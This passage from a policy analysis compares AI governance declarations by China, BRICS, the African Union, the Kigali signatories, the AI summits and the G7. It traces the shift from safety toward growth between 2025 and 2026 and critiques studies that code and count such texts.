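The Rio statement's headings are firmer than its text. Under "AI must be Available to All", the leaders assign the work only to "domestic measures" and development banks. They describe their own actions with verbs like "encourage", "underline" and "seek to support". They announce no fund, and their clearest promise is to coordinate in international forums, including the UN's scientific panel and dialogue on AI.

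The leaders also say little about export controls. They want to avoid "barriers to global AI development and supply chains" but do not say who creates them. They use stronger language in their general declaration of the same day, BRICS's *Rio de Janeiro Declaration* (2025), where they condemn unilateral coercive measures and say that these deepen the digital divide. That paragraph is about sanctions and does not mention AI or chips. China approved both documents, so it evidently accepted a weaker text on AI than its own of 2023, possibly because Brazil and India had less quarrel with Washington over chips.

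In September 2026 the leaders met again in New Delhi and unanimously adopted a 140-point general declaration, according to *BRICS Declaration 2026* (2026). They committed to implementing the Rio statement rather than replacing it. In the main passage on AI, which Mint quotes, they link wider access to AI with its "safety, security, inclusiveness and reliability", using both English words for *anquan*. Elsewhere they call for a "sovereign and self-reliant digital ecosystem".

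Much of what is new in the declaration is about economic growth. Abrar (2026), in *Brics bets on AI, startups as India pushes innovation-led growth agenda*, reports that the leaders welcomed a network of startup incubators and further consideration of an innovation fund, which is still only a concept. The Tribune's *BRICS Delhi Declaration puts AI at the heart of cooperation* (2026) also describes passages in it on AI in electricity grids, manufacturing and finance. India held the chair and wants to become the group's technology hub, so the host influenced the emphasis, as the UK had at Bletchley.

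### The African texts

African governments face more basic shortages. The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which ministers adopted in Accra in July 2024, lists reliable electricity and broadband among AI's requirements. The share of Africans who use the internet doubled between 2015 and 2023, but only to 40%. In 2023, just 30 countries had any supercomputers. Africa also has too few skilled developers and struggles to keep them because they are in demand elsewhere.

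Language is another obstacle. Developers need large amounts of text and recorded speech to build tools that work in a language, and these do not exist for many African languages, such as Wolof. AI from other regions may therefore work poorly in African conditions, even when Africans can obtain it. Equal rights to develop AI, or an end to export controls, would not by themselves supply the missing data.

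The AU assigns most of the work to Africans. It "calls upon" its own commission to draw up a five-year plan and find new ways of raising money, and upon member states to make AI a national priority and mobilise domestic resources. It also asks companies to invest and foreign development partners to support Africa's efforts on data, computing and skills. Its call for action includes no export controls or coercive measures.

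The declaration that African ministers and officials signed in Kigali on 4 April 2025 is shorter and more forceful. AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reproduces the text and lists 52 countries as signatories, along with the AU and Smart Africa, an alliance that promotes digital technology on the continent. They promise that they "shall" do a number of things:

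- train AI practitioners, from schoolchildren to PhD students
- create a framework for open African datasets and open AI models
- deploy "distributed sovereign compute infrastructure" across all regions of Africa, with affordable access for universities and startups
- follow an "Africa-first" approach when they buy AI

The declaration uses "shall", the verb that treaties use for duties, and borrows a treaty's closing formula, but it creates no legal duty and sets no deadlines. It is especially vague about the largest sums. It says a $60 billion Africa AI Fund "will be established" with public, private and philanthropic money, but not who will establish it or what any government will contribute. CIO Africa's *Africa's AI Declaration Is A Good Start* praised the text as bold and comprehensive, but also called it "very, very fluffy in parts".

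| | China 2023 | China 2025 | BRICS 2025 | African Union 2024 | Kigali 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main problem | Unequal rights and foreign obstruction, next to risks from AI | Unequal access, next to safety risks | Unequal capacity, closed markets, fragmented governance | Too little infrastructure, data and skill; risks to African societies | Too little talent, data, computing power and capital |
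| Who has to act | All countries; developers | All parties, especially leading AI countries | Governments, through the UN; development banks | The AU and its members, with partners | African governments, with outside investors |
| Main remedy | Open source, assistance, a UN institution, tiered testing | Infrastructure, training, shared data, safety assessment | Access, fair competition, data and copyright rules | Investment, skills, African datasets, regulation | Sovereign computing, training, a $60 billion fund |
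| Typical verbs | "should", "oppose" | "need to", "encourage" | "must", "encourage" | "calls upon" | "shall", "endorse" |

These differences fit fairly well with what each issuer lacks. China has a large AI industry but cannot freely buy the best chips, so it objects to barriers. Several BRICS members have big markets and creative industries whose data foreign AI companies want, so they have reason to care about competition and copyright. Most African countries still need the equipment and people that AI requires.

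The texts also differ in how much they favour the UN. China and BRICS want AI governance centred on the UN, where developing countries have more votes than in the G7 or the OECD. The signatories in Kigali welcomed the UN's Global Digital Compact and its development goals, but the new institutions they endorsed were an Africa AI Council and an African scientific panel. The label "Global South" is therefore a poor guide to what any of these governments wants from a negotiation on AI.

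### Severe risk

None of the five texts has anything like the Bletchley sentence on catastrophic harm. China's come closest: in 2023 it asked states to work together against misuse of AI by terrorists and organised criminals, and in 2025 it wrote of "unprecedented risks" and wanted AI to be controllable. Neither text describes how people might lose control, mentions biological weapons, or sets the most capable models apart from other AI. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh are more explicit, describing loss of control as one of the risks that China's governance documents are meant to address and devoting a chapter section to preventing major global risks.

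BRICS leaders first discuss safety in paragraph 19 of their 21-paragraph statement. They mention "both immediate and long-term risks", but their examples of misuse are fraud, computer attacks, cybercrime and data manipulation. Their guidelines cover only non-military AI, whereas China in 2023 asked major countries to be prudent with military uses.

The next paragraph of the Rio statement is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. BRICS leaders call for "a prudent approach" and for ethical research. They warn that a few actors might keep AGI to themselves, worsen inequality and make other countries dependent on them. The paragraph does not mention misaligned systems, which were a concern at Bletchley. Elsewhere BRICS leaders call for humans to have "ultimate authority and oversight", so they share the principle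 of human control but do not present AGI as a threat to it.

The main list of risks in the AU's strategy includes carbon emissions, bias, lost jobs, election manipulation and the misuse of indigenous knowledge. It doesn't include catastrophic misuse or loss of control, although a later section of the strategy covers AI safety and security. The AU also asks its commission to hold an annual conference on AI safety and security, and its members to develop rules for "advanced and complex AI Systems". It also notes that in 2021 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights called on states to maintain human control over AI and wanted this codified as a human rights principle. Calls for human control can also come from Beijing or from a summit on frontier models.

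The signatories in Kigali asked for safeguards against harm but did not mention severe risk. Their preamble did refer to the "foundational outcomes" of the summits at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris, so they were probably not hostile to the safety agenda. Governments without frontier developers may think the danger is real but leave the countries that have those developers to deal with it.

That explanation does not work for China, which builds some of the world's most advanced models. Its omission of the most capable systems is therefore more significant than Africa's. But China signed the Bletchley Declaration two weeks after announcing its own initiative, so the omission cannot mean that it rejected frontier risk as a topic.

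### Does sovereignty protect countries or governments?

Critics suspect that the sovereignty language shields domestic control. The Chinese clause on public opinion and social order is the most open to this criticism. If each state decides what counts as interference, a government can invoke the clause against foreign news and criticism as readily as against propaganda. Huang links the clause to fears of losing control that Chinese policymakers voiced after ChatGPT's release, and notes that China's domestic AI regulations are partly meant to control the information environment. China had also endorsed UNESCO's recommendation in 2021, including a call to end mass surveillance that would have banned China's own practices. According to an editor's note in the article, Chinese authorities had recently blocked Hugging Face, a website where developers share open models, while China was calling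 for open source abroad.

The BRICS statement gives governments similar latitude. BRICS leaders want countries to address AI risks "in accordance with national policies and security considerations", which a government could cite to keep outside evaluators away from a surveillance system. The phrase about "national circumstances" in the Bletchley Declaration would also help such a government, although that declaration contains much less about sovereignty.

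Supporters can reply that the dependence is real. The BRICS countries' science academies, which have no obvious interest in censorship, complained in INSA's *Joint Statement for the BRICS Science Academies Forum 2026* (2026) that AI capability remains concentrated in a few countries and firms. A state that rents all its computing power abroad can lose it if prices rise or another government decides to cut it off. Even the Kigali declaration's call for African sovereignty needed outside help, since the company Qhala unveiled the declaration with support from the American Gates Foundation, according to The Star's *Milestone as Qhala launches Africa AI Declaration at global summit* (2025).

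The charge and the reply mostly concern different clauses. African governments that ask for "sovereign compute" want data centres on their own continent, which makes sense for democracies and dictatorships alike. A ban on disturbing the "social order" does not reduce dependence on foreign chips. Concern for sovereignty also need not excuse domestic abuses. The AU lists both foreign influence and the unlawful surveillance of citizens as threats to democracy and human rights. BRICS leaders added the words "while upholding fundamental rights" to their sovereignty paragraph but provided no way to check compliance.

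Data is the hard case because keeping citizens' medical or phone records on servers at home makes it harder for foreign companies to exploit them but easier for the country's own police to search them. Whether this protects citizens depends on the country's courts and privacy laws, which a joint declaration can do very little to change.

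## How the summit and G7 texts moved away from safety, 2025 to 2026

Governments held four AI summits in the same series between November 2023 and February 2026, each with a new host, so the summit texts can be roughly compared over time. The G7 texts can be too, because the group has the same seven member countries every year. Severe risk from frontier AI dropped out of both sets of texts in 2025 and was replaced mostly by growth and only partly by development.

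### Paris, February 2025

France gave its summit a broader scope than the two before it. The Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) lists five topics: AI for the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety, which the Bletchley summit was named for, is not one of them.

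The Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published in full, has six main priorities:

- access to AI, to reduce digital divides
- AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy"
- innovation without market concentration
- good effects on work and labour markets
- sustainability
- international cooperation on governance

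The priority on access concerns development. The signatories also stress the "need and urgency" of narrowing inequalities and helping developing countries build AI capacity. They report that founding members have launched a platform for public interest AI to support projects on data, computing power, talent and finance. At Bletchley, governments had only welcomed help for developing countries.

The priority on innovation is about economic growth, even though it uses the word "development". Its stated purpose is "industrial recovery and development", which a country could achieve without sharing anything.

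The passage on safety in the Paris statement is mostly about earlier work. The signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits and note the voluntary commitments launched there. "Safety" occurs four times in the statement, once in the name of the Bletchley summit. "Risks" occurs once, in a reference to risks to information integrity, such as disinformation. In Seoul, ministers had aimed to have proposals on thresholds for severe risk ready before the Paris summit, but the statement contains no thresholds and does not mention severe risk or frontier models.

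### Kananaskis, June 2025

Four months later, G7 leaders meeting in Kananaskis, Canada, went further. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025), an analysis on the legal site Lawfare, points out that their statement on "AI for prosperity" never uses the word "safety". "Safe" occurs once, in the title of an older action plan. "Risks" also occurs once, referring to a development concern, the "risks of disruption and exclusion" that worry developing countries.

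Kraus concludes that the G7 had considerably narrowed its attention to risk, and the text supports this. The leaders refer four times to "negative externalities", meaning harms to other people, but only in connection with energy. They do not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or models that copy themselves, all of which the G7 had included in its Hiroshima code less than two years before.

Most of the statement is about economic growth. The leaders promise to speed up the use of AI in government and in small and medium-sized businesses, and to meet the energy needs of data centres. An annex on adoption says that AI can "unlock competitiveness" and bring prosperity to the firms and countries that integrate it.

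In the last of the four commitments, the leaders undertake to form partnerships with emerging and developing countries to bridge gaps in infrastructure and capacity, invest in locally led innovations and work with local universities. The statement contains more of this development language than the Hiroshima code. It lists several existing programmes but no sum of money, and the universities are to get access to AI "on mutually agreed terms".

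The leaders also gave the Hiroshima process a new purpose. In 2023 it had produced a list of precautions for developers. Now the leaders wanted to use its results to "grow business and consumer confidence" so that more small firms would adopt AI. Some safety work continued in support of that goal, as the leaders still promised to publicise the framework through which companies report how they follow the precautions.

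### New Delhi, February 2026

India organised its summit around seven themes, which it called *chakras*, and the New Delhi Declaration has a passage on each. The table follows the official text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026).

| Passage | Main initiative | Growth or development language |
|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | Development: affordable access, so that "all countries" can develop and use AI |
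| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons, a platform for spreading successful uses of AI | Mostly growth: wide adoption, with "economic and social development" as the result |
| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tools, benchmarks and best practices | Little of either, except that policy should "enable innovation" |
| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions | Partly development: fewer barriers to research infrastructure |
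| Access for social empowerment | A platform for exchanging knowledge and practices | Unclear: opportunities for "all sections of society", with nothing on gaps between countries |
| Human capital | Principles for reskilling and a playbook on the AI workforce | Mostly growth: skills for an "AI driven economy" |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Principles and a playbook on efficient, resilient AI | Both: cheaper systems that widen access and speed up local innovation |

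The signatories "take note of" initiatives six times. Diplomats use this phrase to acknowledge something without approving it, so it is weaker than "welcome". The signatories call themselves "committed" only once, to advancing their "shared aspirations".

The seven New Delhi passages use "voluntary" ten times and "non-binding" three times. The repetition has no legal effect, but it probably reassured governments that feared the initiatives would become binding rules. All seven passages contain such wording, which Russia had to bargain for at UNESCO in 2021.

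The signatories say less about sovereignty. In the preamble, they undertake to cooperate "while respecting national sovereignty", and the clause on the charter adds respect for national laws. They do not connect sovereignty with dependence on foreign technology, which was a major theme of the BRICS statement. A government could read the phrase as protecting it from foreign rules, but not as promising it data centres of its own.

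The New Delhi declaration contains less development language than the Paris statement, even though New Delhi hosted the first summit of the series in the Global South. The terms "developing countries", "capacity building", "digital divide" and "inclusive" all appear in the Paris text, but none appears in the New Delhi one. The New Delhi preamble opens with the aim of sharing AI's benefits, but the signatories do not identify which countries lack access or who should help them.

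The main investments announced around the summit were also aimed more at growth than at safety. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reports a $200 billion boost. According to *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), a note by the consultancy DGA Group, two Indian conglomerates made pledges for AI infrastructure and energy, with Reliance pledging $110 billion and Adani $100 billion. This investment may greatly help India, itself a developing country, but it does not provide computing power to a poorer country such as Malawi.

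### What the word count shows

CEPA, a policy institute that works on transatlantic relations, observed that the New Delhi Declaration "does not use 'risk' or 'safety' at all". A count in the official text confirms this. The words "safe", "harm", "frontier" and "misuse" do not occur either.

The count misses the vocabulary that replaced these words. The signatories call "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" foundational to trust and to AI's benefits. They also recognise the importance of security in AI systems, industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions and suitable policy frameworks. "Robust" and "trustworthy" cover part of what engineers mean by safety, but "secure" does not cover a model that deceives its own operators.

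CEPA also slightly misquotes this passage as saying that the "potential security aspects remain important". The signatories called "deepening our understanding" of those aspects important, which is an even weaker statement than CEPA's version.

Some of the safety content was in other documents. According to DGA Group, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google committed in New Delhi to extend safety testing to more languages. This could matter a lot in countries where people use AI in languages that developers rarely test. The Trusted AI Commons might also help, although it had not launched publicly when DGA Group wrote.

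A count of the final text also does not show what negotiators took out. The Carnegie Endowment's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report* lists "safe and trusted AI" and "inclusion for social empowerment" among the summit's working groups. In the declaration, these became "Secure and Trusted AI" and "Access for Social Empowerment". A December 2025 press release from India's Press Information Bureau described plans for an "AI Safety Commons for the Global South". DGA Group says that negotiators renamed it the Trusted AI Commons and that external pressure appears to have softened some provisions, but it does not say who applied the pressure.

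The new wording was in place before the leaders arrived. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft that EU officials circulated on 10 February, already has the new names and is nearly identical to the final text. The renaming of the commons therefore probably happened in the two months before the summit.

The negotiators removed a safety word and a development word, "inclusion", from the same text. If poorer countries had pushed safety aside to make room for their own concerns, "inclusion" should have stayed in.

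### The partial return of risk in the G7, 2026

On 29 May 2026, G7 digital ministers met in Paris and made "secure" AI their first priority, ahead of adoption by smaller firms. They recognised that malicious actors may misuse AI to carry out cyberattacks and to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. No summit declaration or G7 leaders' text of 2025 had been so specific about severe harm. The ministers also planned talks on making frameworks for assessing AI risk easier to compare, to include members of the international network of government AI testing bodies, most of which began as safety institutes.

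This was only a partial return to the Hiroshima code. The ministers wanted a "pro-innovation approach" to the risks and did not mention self-replicating models or loss of human control. Their closest reference was to risks from "design flaws".

The ministers did not use the word "safety" in the section on secure AI. Yet the UK government's *G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Declaration* (2026), a web page that introduces the text, lists "AI safety" as its first subject. At least one signatory evidently regarded "secure AI" and "AI safety" as interchangeable, which is another reason to be careful with word counts.

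The ministers still emphasized growth. They wanted digital technologies to "strengthen national competitiveness" and devoted a section to adoption for economic growth. Their main development passage describes a hub that works with African partners to expand computing power and support startups. The hub also aims to "accelerate AI adoption" in Africa, which would benefit African users and quite possibly the G7 companies that supply them.

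In June, the leaders' growth statement from Évian included one paragraph on frontier AI, between passages on financial institutions and trade imbalances. The G7 leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss AI's opportunities and "potential risks", including those in the financial sector, while considering productivity and labour markets. They also asked a group of cyber experts to share more information. The reference to productivity is growth language, but the paragraph contains no development language, even though Egypt and Kenya supported the statement as partner countries. It also contains no requests to AI developers.

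The G7 leaders used much stronger safety language in a separate call on protecting minors online. They wanted services to be "safe-by-design", with risk assessments and default safety settings for chatbots. Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea supported the call. In the same call, the leaders supported "impartial evaluations" of AI models, meant to measure effects on minors. In *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, Bitter (2026) cites this support more broadly, as a sign of cooperation on AI in general.

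Recent events help explain the interest in frontier models. According to Reuters' *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (2026), cybersecurity experts worried that Mythos, an Anthropic model that finds flaws in software, could also strengthen attacks. Shortly before the summit, the US government told Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its advanced models. Bitter writes that Anthropic then shut down two models worldwide.

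At Évian the leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" outside the US access to such models. Rich allies had faced the kind of dependence that BRICS leaders had complained about a year earlier, but the scheme would do nothing for a poor country that Washington did not trust.

### What drove the change

The host country's influence is clearest at the Paris summit. France chose the broader list of topics, and Kraus notes that it began planning the summit well before Donald Trump won the 2024 US election. In late 2023, France had joined Germany and Italy in opposing EU rules for general-purpose AI models. By then the French AI company Mistral had raised €105 million, and one of its co-founders, a former minister, warned that the EU's AI Act could kill the company.

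Commercial competition is therefore also a plausible cause, and it predates the change of government in Washington. CEPA describes the Paris summit as a contest over who could fund computing power, in which France announced investments of €109 billion. Governments seeking such investment have a reason to talk about opportunity.

The new US administration had a more direct effect on some wording. Agence Europe's *G7 agrees to protect minors online* reports that American reservations made the joint statement from the G7 ministers' meeting in May 2026 less ambitious on the sustainability of data centres. Kraus argues that the administration and its allies often see "AI safety" as a euphemism for left-wing social policy, including on diversity. If so, American objections could explain why both "safe" and "inclusion" disappeared from the New Delhi headings. The US refused to sign in Paris and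 then endorsed the New Delhi text, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

There is less evidence that developing countries wanted safety removed. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) says the shift reflects much of the world's desire to take part in AI and its fear of exclusion. These motives can explain the clauses on affordable access but not the missing words on risk, because India had itself planned a safety commons for the Global South. At one session of the New Delhi summit, participants discussed how developing economies could shape safety and standards together instead of remaining "rule-takers", according to the Government of India's *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards* (2026).

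These causes cannot be separated using the summit series alone, because the host, the year, the participants and AI itself all changed from one meeting to the next. By the Carnegie Endowment's count, participation grew from 27 countries at Bletchley to over 100 in Paris. A larger and more varied group would probably have produced a broader text under any host.

Two G7 summits in Canada, both held while Trump was US president, allow a more controlled comparison. Kirton (2025), in *G7 AI Governance*, counted the AI commitments that leaders made at each. At Charlevoix in 2018, 21 of 24 commitments (88%) dealt with risks. At Kananaskis in 2025, only eight did (about 17%). Trump's presence alone therefore cannot explain the low figure. But his second administration was more hostile to AI rules than his first, and AI had become a far larger industry. Kirton also interprets risk broadly. The 2018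 commitments covered privacy, stereotypes and job training, among other things, so the fall does not measure a loss of interest in catastrophic risk.

France hosted both the Paris summit of February 2025 and the G7 ministers' meeting of May 2026, and Trump was in office for both. The later text is much more explicit about severe misuse. Neither the host country nor the American president can explain that difference. A likely reason is the growing ability of models to find and exploit software flaws, although a small group of rich allies may also find it easier to agree on such language than about 60 signatories do.

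The most likely explanation is that hosts and competition broadened the agenda, and drafters then removed particular words because the United States objected to them. Demands from poorer countries probably explain some of what the drafters added, but little of what they cut.

### Abandoned or widened?

CEPA and Kraus regard the change as a retreat. CEPA writes that the world of 2023, in which leaders talked about testing and shared research, "has vanished". Kraus also cites changes to institutions. The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The American institute dropped "safety" from its name and took on the task of guarding US technology against burdensome foreign regulation. Amba Kak, who had criticised Bletchley for neglecting present harms, also criticises New Delhi, calling its agenda "AI-industry approved"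 in Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*.

Others think that governments widened the agenda while safety work carried on elsewhere. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) says the conversation began with existential risk and "progressively broadened". Brookings says that safety "abides" and gives several examples. An international panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published a new report on AI risks before the New Delhi summit. The OECD was working on a second version of the Hiroshima reporting framework, and the American institute still convened the international network. In a Carnegie Endowment podcast, Balaraman Ravindran, who co-chaired the summit's working group on safe and trusted AI, also disputes that India left frontier risks behind. Dawn (2026) reported that even the safety campaigner Stuart Russell found the New Delhi commitments "not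 completely inconsequential".

The two sides disagree less about the facts than about how much weight to give them. Kraus also lists continuing work, including joint testing by several safety institutes and a first AI dialogue between the UK and China, but calls such examples "increasingly the exception". DGA Group noticed the same division in New Delhi, where weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control came up often at side events but hardly at all when political and industry leaders spoke in public. Experts can keep testing models without a declaration, but they cannot commit governments to act on the results, and the thresholds that ministers planned in Seoul required that commitment.

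The Paris statement can fairly be said to have widened the agenda, with safety remaining one concern among many. That description does not fit the Kananaskis statement, which left out severe risk, or the New Delhi Declaration, which reduced it to "security aspects". Given the G7 ministers' text of 2026, however, it is too strong to say that the summit and G7 texts as a whole abandoned safety.

New Delhi also does not fully fit the claim that safety moved to other channels. The obvious channel was the UN, with its new scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Paris signatories had reaffirmed their commitment to start both. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) calls it striking that the New Delhi Declaration mentions neither, although the dialogue was due to open in Geneva less than five months later.

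## Studies that code and count the texts

Several research teams have coded AI governance documents, meaning they scored them against a fixed list of categories. Their results conflict largely because they measured different things. Researchers who record whether a topic appears tend to find that governments agree, while those who grade how much weight it gets tend to find them divided.

### How coding turns a document into data

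Researchers write a codebook, a list of categories with rules for deciding when a passage belongs in each. Coders then read every document and record a number for each category. The simplest codebooks use 1 for present and 0 for absent, and others use grades such as 0, 0.5 and 1. This produces a table with one row per document and one column per category, which researchers can use to compare groups or follow changes over time.

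The results depend heavily on the coding rules, as this invented clause shows: "We welcome efforts to help developing countries to test AI systems before use." A coder who records presence would enter a 1 for both development and safety. A coder who grades emphasis might enter 0.5 for each, because the governments only welcome the efforts. A program that counts the word "safety" would find nothing, as happened with the New Delhi Declaration.

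Some researchers let software find the categories instead. In topic modelling, a program groups sentences with similar meanings and lists the typical words of each group, and people then name the groups. Topic modelling works well for large collections, but it identifies what a text is about rather than what its signatories promise. For example, "access to computing power" is the same topic whether a government offers it or asks for it.

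Because grading requires judgement, careful teams have two people code the same documents separately and report how often they agreed, corrected for chance. If two coders agree on 80% of the grades and would have agreed on a third of them by chance, they have achieved 70% of the agreement that was possible beyond chance.

### An index of fifteen instruments

Guey and colleagues made the most direct attempt to measure the split between safety and development. In a draft of June 2026, they graded how strongly each of fifteen AI governance instruments and institutions emphasises seven families of principles, using 0, 0.5 or 1. They combined five of the seven families into one score:

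orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A negative score means that a text leans towards rights and safety, and a positive score means that it leans towards sovereignty and development. The researchers separately graded each case from 0 to 2 for its emphasis on closing the global AI divide.

| Orientation | Cases, with the separate development grade in brackets |
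|---|---|
| −2.0 | EU AI Act (0) |
| −1.5 | G7 Hiroshima process (0); Council of Europe convention (0) |
| −1.0 | Bletchley Declaration (0); OECD principles (0); international network of AI safety institutes (0); GPAI (1) |
| −0.5 | Seoul Declaration (1) |
| 0.0 | UN Global Dialogue and scientific panel (2); guide by ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states (1) |
| +1.0 | UNESCO recommendation (2) |
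| +1.5 | China's 2023 initiative (2); African Union strategy (2) |
| +2.0 | BRICS statement of 2025 (2); WAICO as proposed (2) |

The EU AI Act's score of −2.0 is the lowest possible. A text gets this score only if it has full marks for rights and safety and zero for the other three families. Most other scores could come from several combinations, and the paper gives only the total.

The eight Western-led cases average about −1.2 and the other seven about +1.1. The two groups do not overlap, since no Western-led case scores above −0.5 and no other case scores below 0. On the separate development scale, six of the eight Western-led cases get 0 and six of the other seven get 2. Of all the coding studies, this one most strongly supports the hypothesis of two opposed camps.

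### What the formula builds in

The scale runs from −2 to +3 because three families add to the score and only two subtract from it. A text with full marks in all five families would score +1 although it favoured none of them. UNESCO's recommendation scores +1, so it may be balanced rather than inclined towards development. Averaging each side before subtracting would remove this imbalance.

Subtraction is a more serious flaw because it treats safety and development as opposites. If governments added a strong section on safety to a development text and changed nothing else, its score could fall by a full point, as though they had lost interest in development. If governments share one list of concerns, many texts should insist on both safety and development, but such texts can score 0, the same as texts that mention neither.

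A text can have a high positive score and still include safety. Guey and colleagues quote "safety and controllability" as one of six principles in China's 2025 action plan. A text with full marks for sovereignty, development, openness and safety, and none for rights, would score +2.0, the same as WAICO.

The formula also counts rights and safety together, although many of Bletchley's critics wanted more attention to rights and less to frontier AI. The Council of Europe's human rights convention and the G7's code for the most advanced AI systems both score −1.5. On the other side of the formula, a demand for data centres counts the same as a demand for non-interference.

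The formula does not include growth, so a declaration only about investment and adoption would score about 0, close to the UN Global Dialogue. The G7 leaders' 2025 statement on prosperity is fairly close to such a declaration, but the sample represents the G7 only through its Hiroshima process. Kraus describes the group's tone on AI as moving over the past decade from early enthusiasm to concern about safety and back, so a text from one year does not represent the G7 well.

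A text's placement can depend on a single judgement. Bletchley scores 0 out of 2 on the development scale, despite its clause on capacity building. If the coders also gave it 0 for development in the orientation formula, half a mark for that clause would raise its orientation from −1.0 to −0.5, level with Seoul. Another half mark, perhaps for the passage on respecting national circumstances, would raise it to 0, level with the UN Global Dialogue.

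The paper's main claim also depends on a half-point difference in scores. Guey and colleagues argue that only WAICO and China's 2023 initiative combine membership open to every state with an orientation towards sovereignty and development. UNESCO is just as open and scores +1.0 on orientation, while China's initiative scores +1.5, so the claim holds only if the cutoff falls between those two scores.

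Coding errors affect the group averages much less. Giving Bletchley half a mark would raise the Western-led average by only 0.06. Even if every Western-led score were half a point too low and every other score half a point too high, the corrected averages would still be about −0.7 and +0.6. Random coding errors are therefore unlikely to explain the gap, though a biased formula or sample could.

The sample mixes declarations with a law, a treaty and several organisations. The law, the EU's AI Act, regulates products and has little reason to promise laboratories abroad, so its low development grade is weak evidence of what the EU wants from diplomacy. China appears twice. Without the AI Act, the Council of Europe convention and WAICO, the averages would be −1.0 and +1.0, so these cases exaggerate the gap only slightly. But Guey and colleagues also chose the cases to represent each of four blocs,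 so the sample can show how the blocs differ but not how many texts fall between them.

The authors acknowledge several of these limits. They write that reasonable readers may grade individual cases differently, and that they imposed the two axes of their map rather than deriving them from the data. They assessed WAICO from its stated intentions, and their fifteen cases are a cross-section of a field with more than a hundred bodies. They did not test agreement between coders, but call doing so "a natural next step". They have released the dataset so that others can contest the grades, and they offer predictions about WAICO's membership as a further test.

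### African national strategies

Guey and colleagues included one African text, the AU's continental strategy. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) examined the AI strategies and policy frameworks of thirteen African countries and the AU. They also read 35 speeches, press releases and public statements that ten governments and the AU issued between 2023 and 2026.

They graded each strategy on its tone, its emphasis on development, its attention to safety, and how specific it was about institutions, monitoring and enforcement. All fourteen strategies rated High on development. On safety, the grades were spread out:

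- High: Nigeria and Morocco
- Medium-High: Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda and the AU
- Medium: South Africa
- Low: Côte d'Ivoire, Senegal, Egypt, Zambia, Benin and Mauritania

Iluobe and Selvan conclude that African governments pay comparatively little attention to safety. Their development grade is High in every case, so their grades do not show that interest in development causes this. On safety, Nigeria's strategy rates High and Benin's rates Low. If the two were otherwise alike, Guey and colleagues' formula would place Nigeria further than Benin from the development end of its scale, despite their identical development grades.

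"Safety" is also very broad here, covering ethics, governance and risk management. Iluobe and Selvan divide it into "proximate" safety (near-term harms such as disinformation and bias) and "structural" safety (longer-term dangers such as concentrated power, weaker human oversight and AI systems with goals that conflict with human welfare). They found that the strategies and speeches dealt overwhelmingly with proximate harms and largely left out structural ones.

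The distinction between the two is hard to apply. According to the same study, Kenya's strategy treats data colonialism and the power of platforms as governance challenges. Both arguably concern dependence and concentrated power, which belong under structural safety. African governments may therefore be more worried about structural risks than the summary suggests, though mainly about dependence on foreign companies rather than loss of control over AI.

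The speeches sometimes rated differently from the strategies. Ethiopia's strategy rated Medium-High on safety, but its speeches rated Low. Morocco's speeches were the only set in the study to rate below High on development. A government's apparent priorities thus depend partly on the kind of document, so comparing a summit declaration with a national strategy requires caution.

The study reports no test of agreement between coders. It also has no comparison group outside Africa, so it cannot show that African governments neglect safety more than others do. Iluobe and Selvan say that Africa is not unique in putting adoption ahead of governance.

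### The Global Index on Responsible AI

*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) compares 135 countries. Researchers in each country answered standard questions about what the government had done between November 2023 and September 2025, producing 68,138 data points. The index takes a human rights approach and measures national governance rather than declarations.

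Each country gets a score out of 100. AI policies and their implementation make up 60% of the score, the work of civil society groups 10%, and general conditions, such as the rule of law and affordable devices, the remaining 30%. The researchers then deduct points for credible evidence that a government has used AI in ways that pose an unacceptable risk, such as mass biometric surveillance. They found such evidence in 35 countries.

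Under the UN's classification of developed and developing economies, countries in the Global North average 55 points and those in the Global South 27. The gap is not a direct measure of how much countries care about responsible AI, because wealth affects many of the general conditions and helps governments put policies into practice. Adams and colleagues found evidence of implementation for 66% of the policy areas covered in the North and 45% in the South.

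The policies differ even more in legal force. Where a policy covers a topic in the index, it is non-binding in 78% of cases in the South and 42% in the North. Between the first and second editions of the index, Northern countries accounted for 67 of 76 gains in enforceability, and 51 of those came from the EU AI Act. Without that law, there would be 16 gains in the North and nine in the South, although the South has far more countries.

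The findings on safety do not fit well with the idea of opposed camps. Only two topics were fairly consistent priorities across regions: transparency and explainability, and safety and security. Between the two editions, about 30 countries newly adopted a policy covering safety and security, and 20 of them, including Ethiopia, Nepal and Peru, are outside Europe. In Europe, nine of the ten new cases came from the AI Act. Many governments elsewhere evidently added safety to their national policies without such a regional law.

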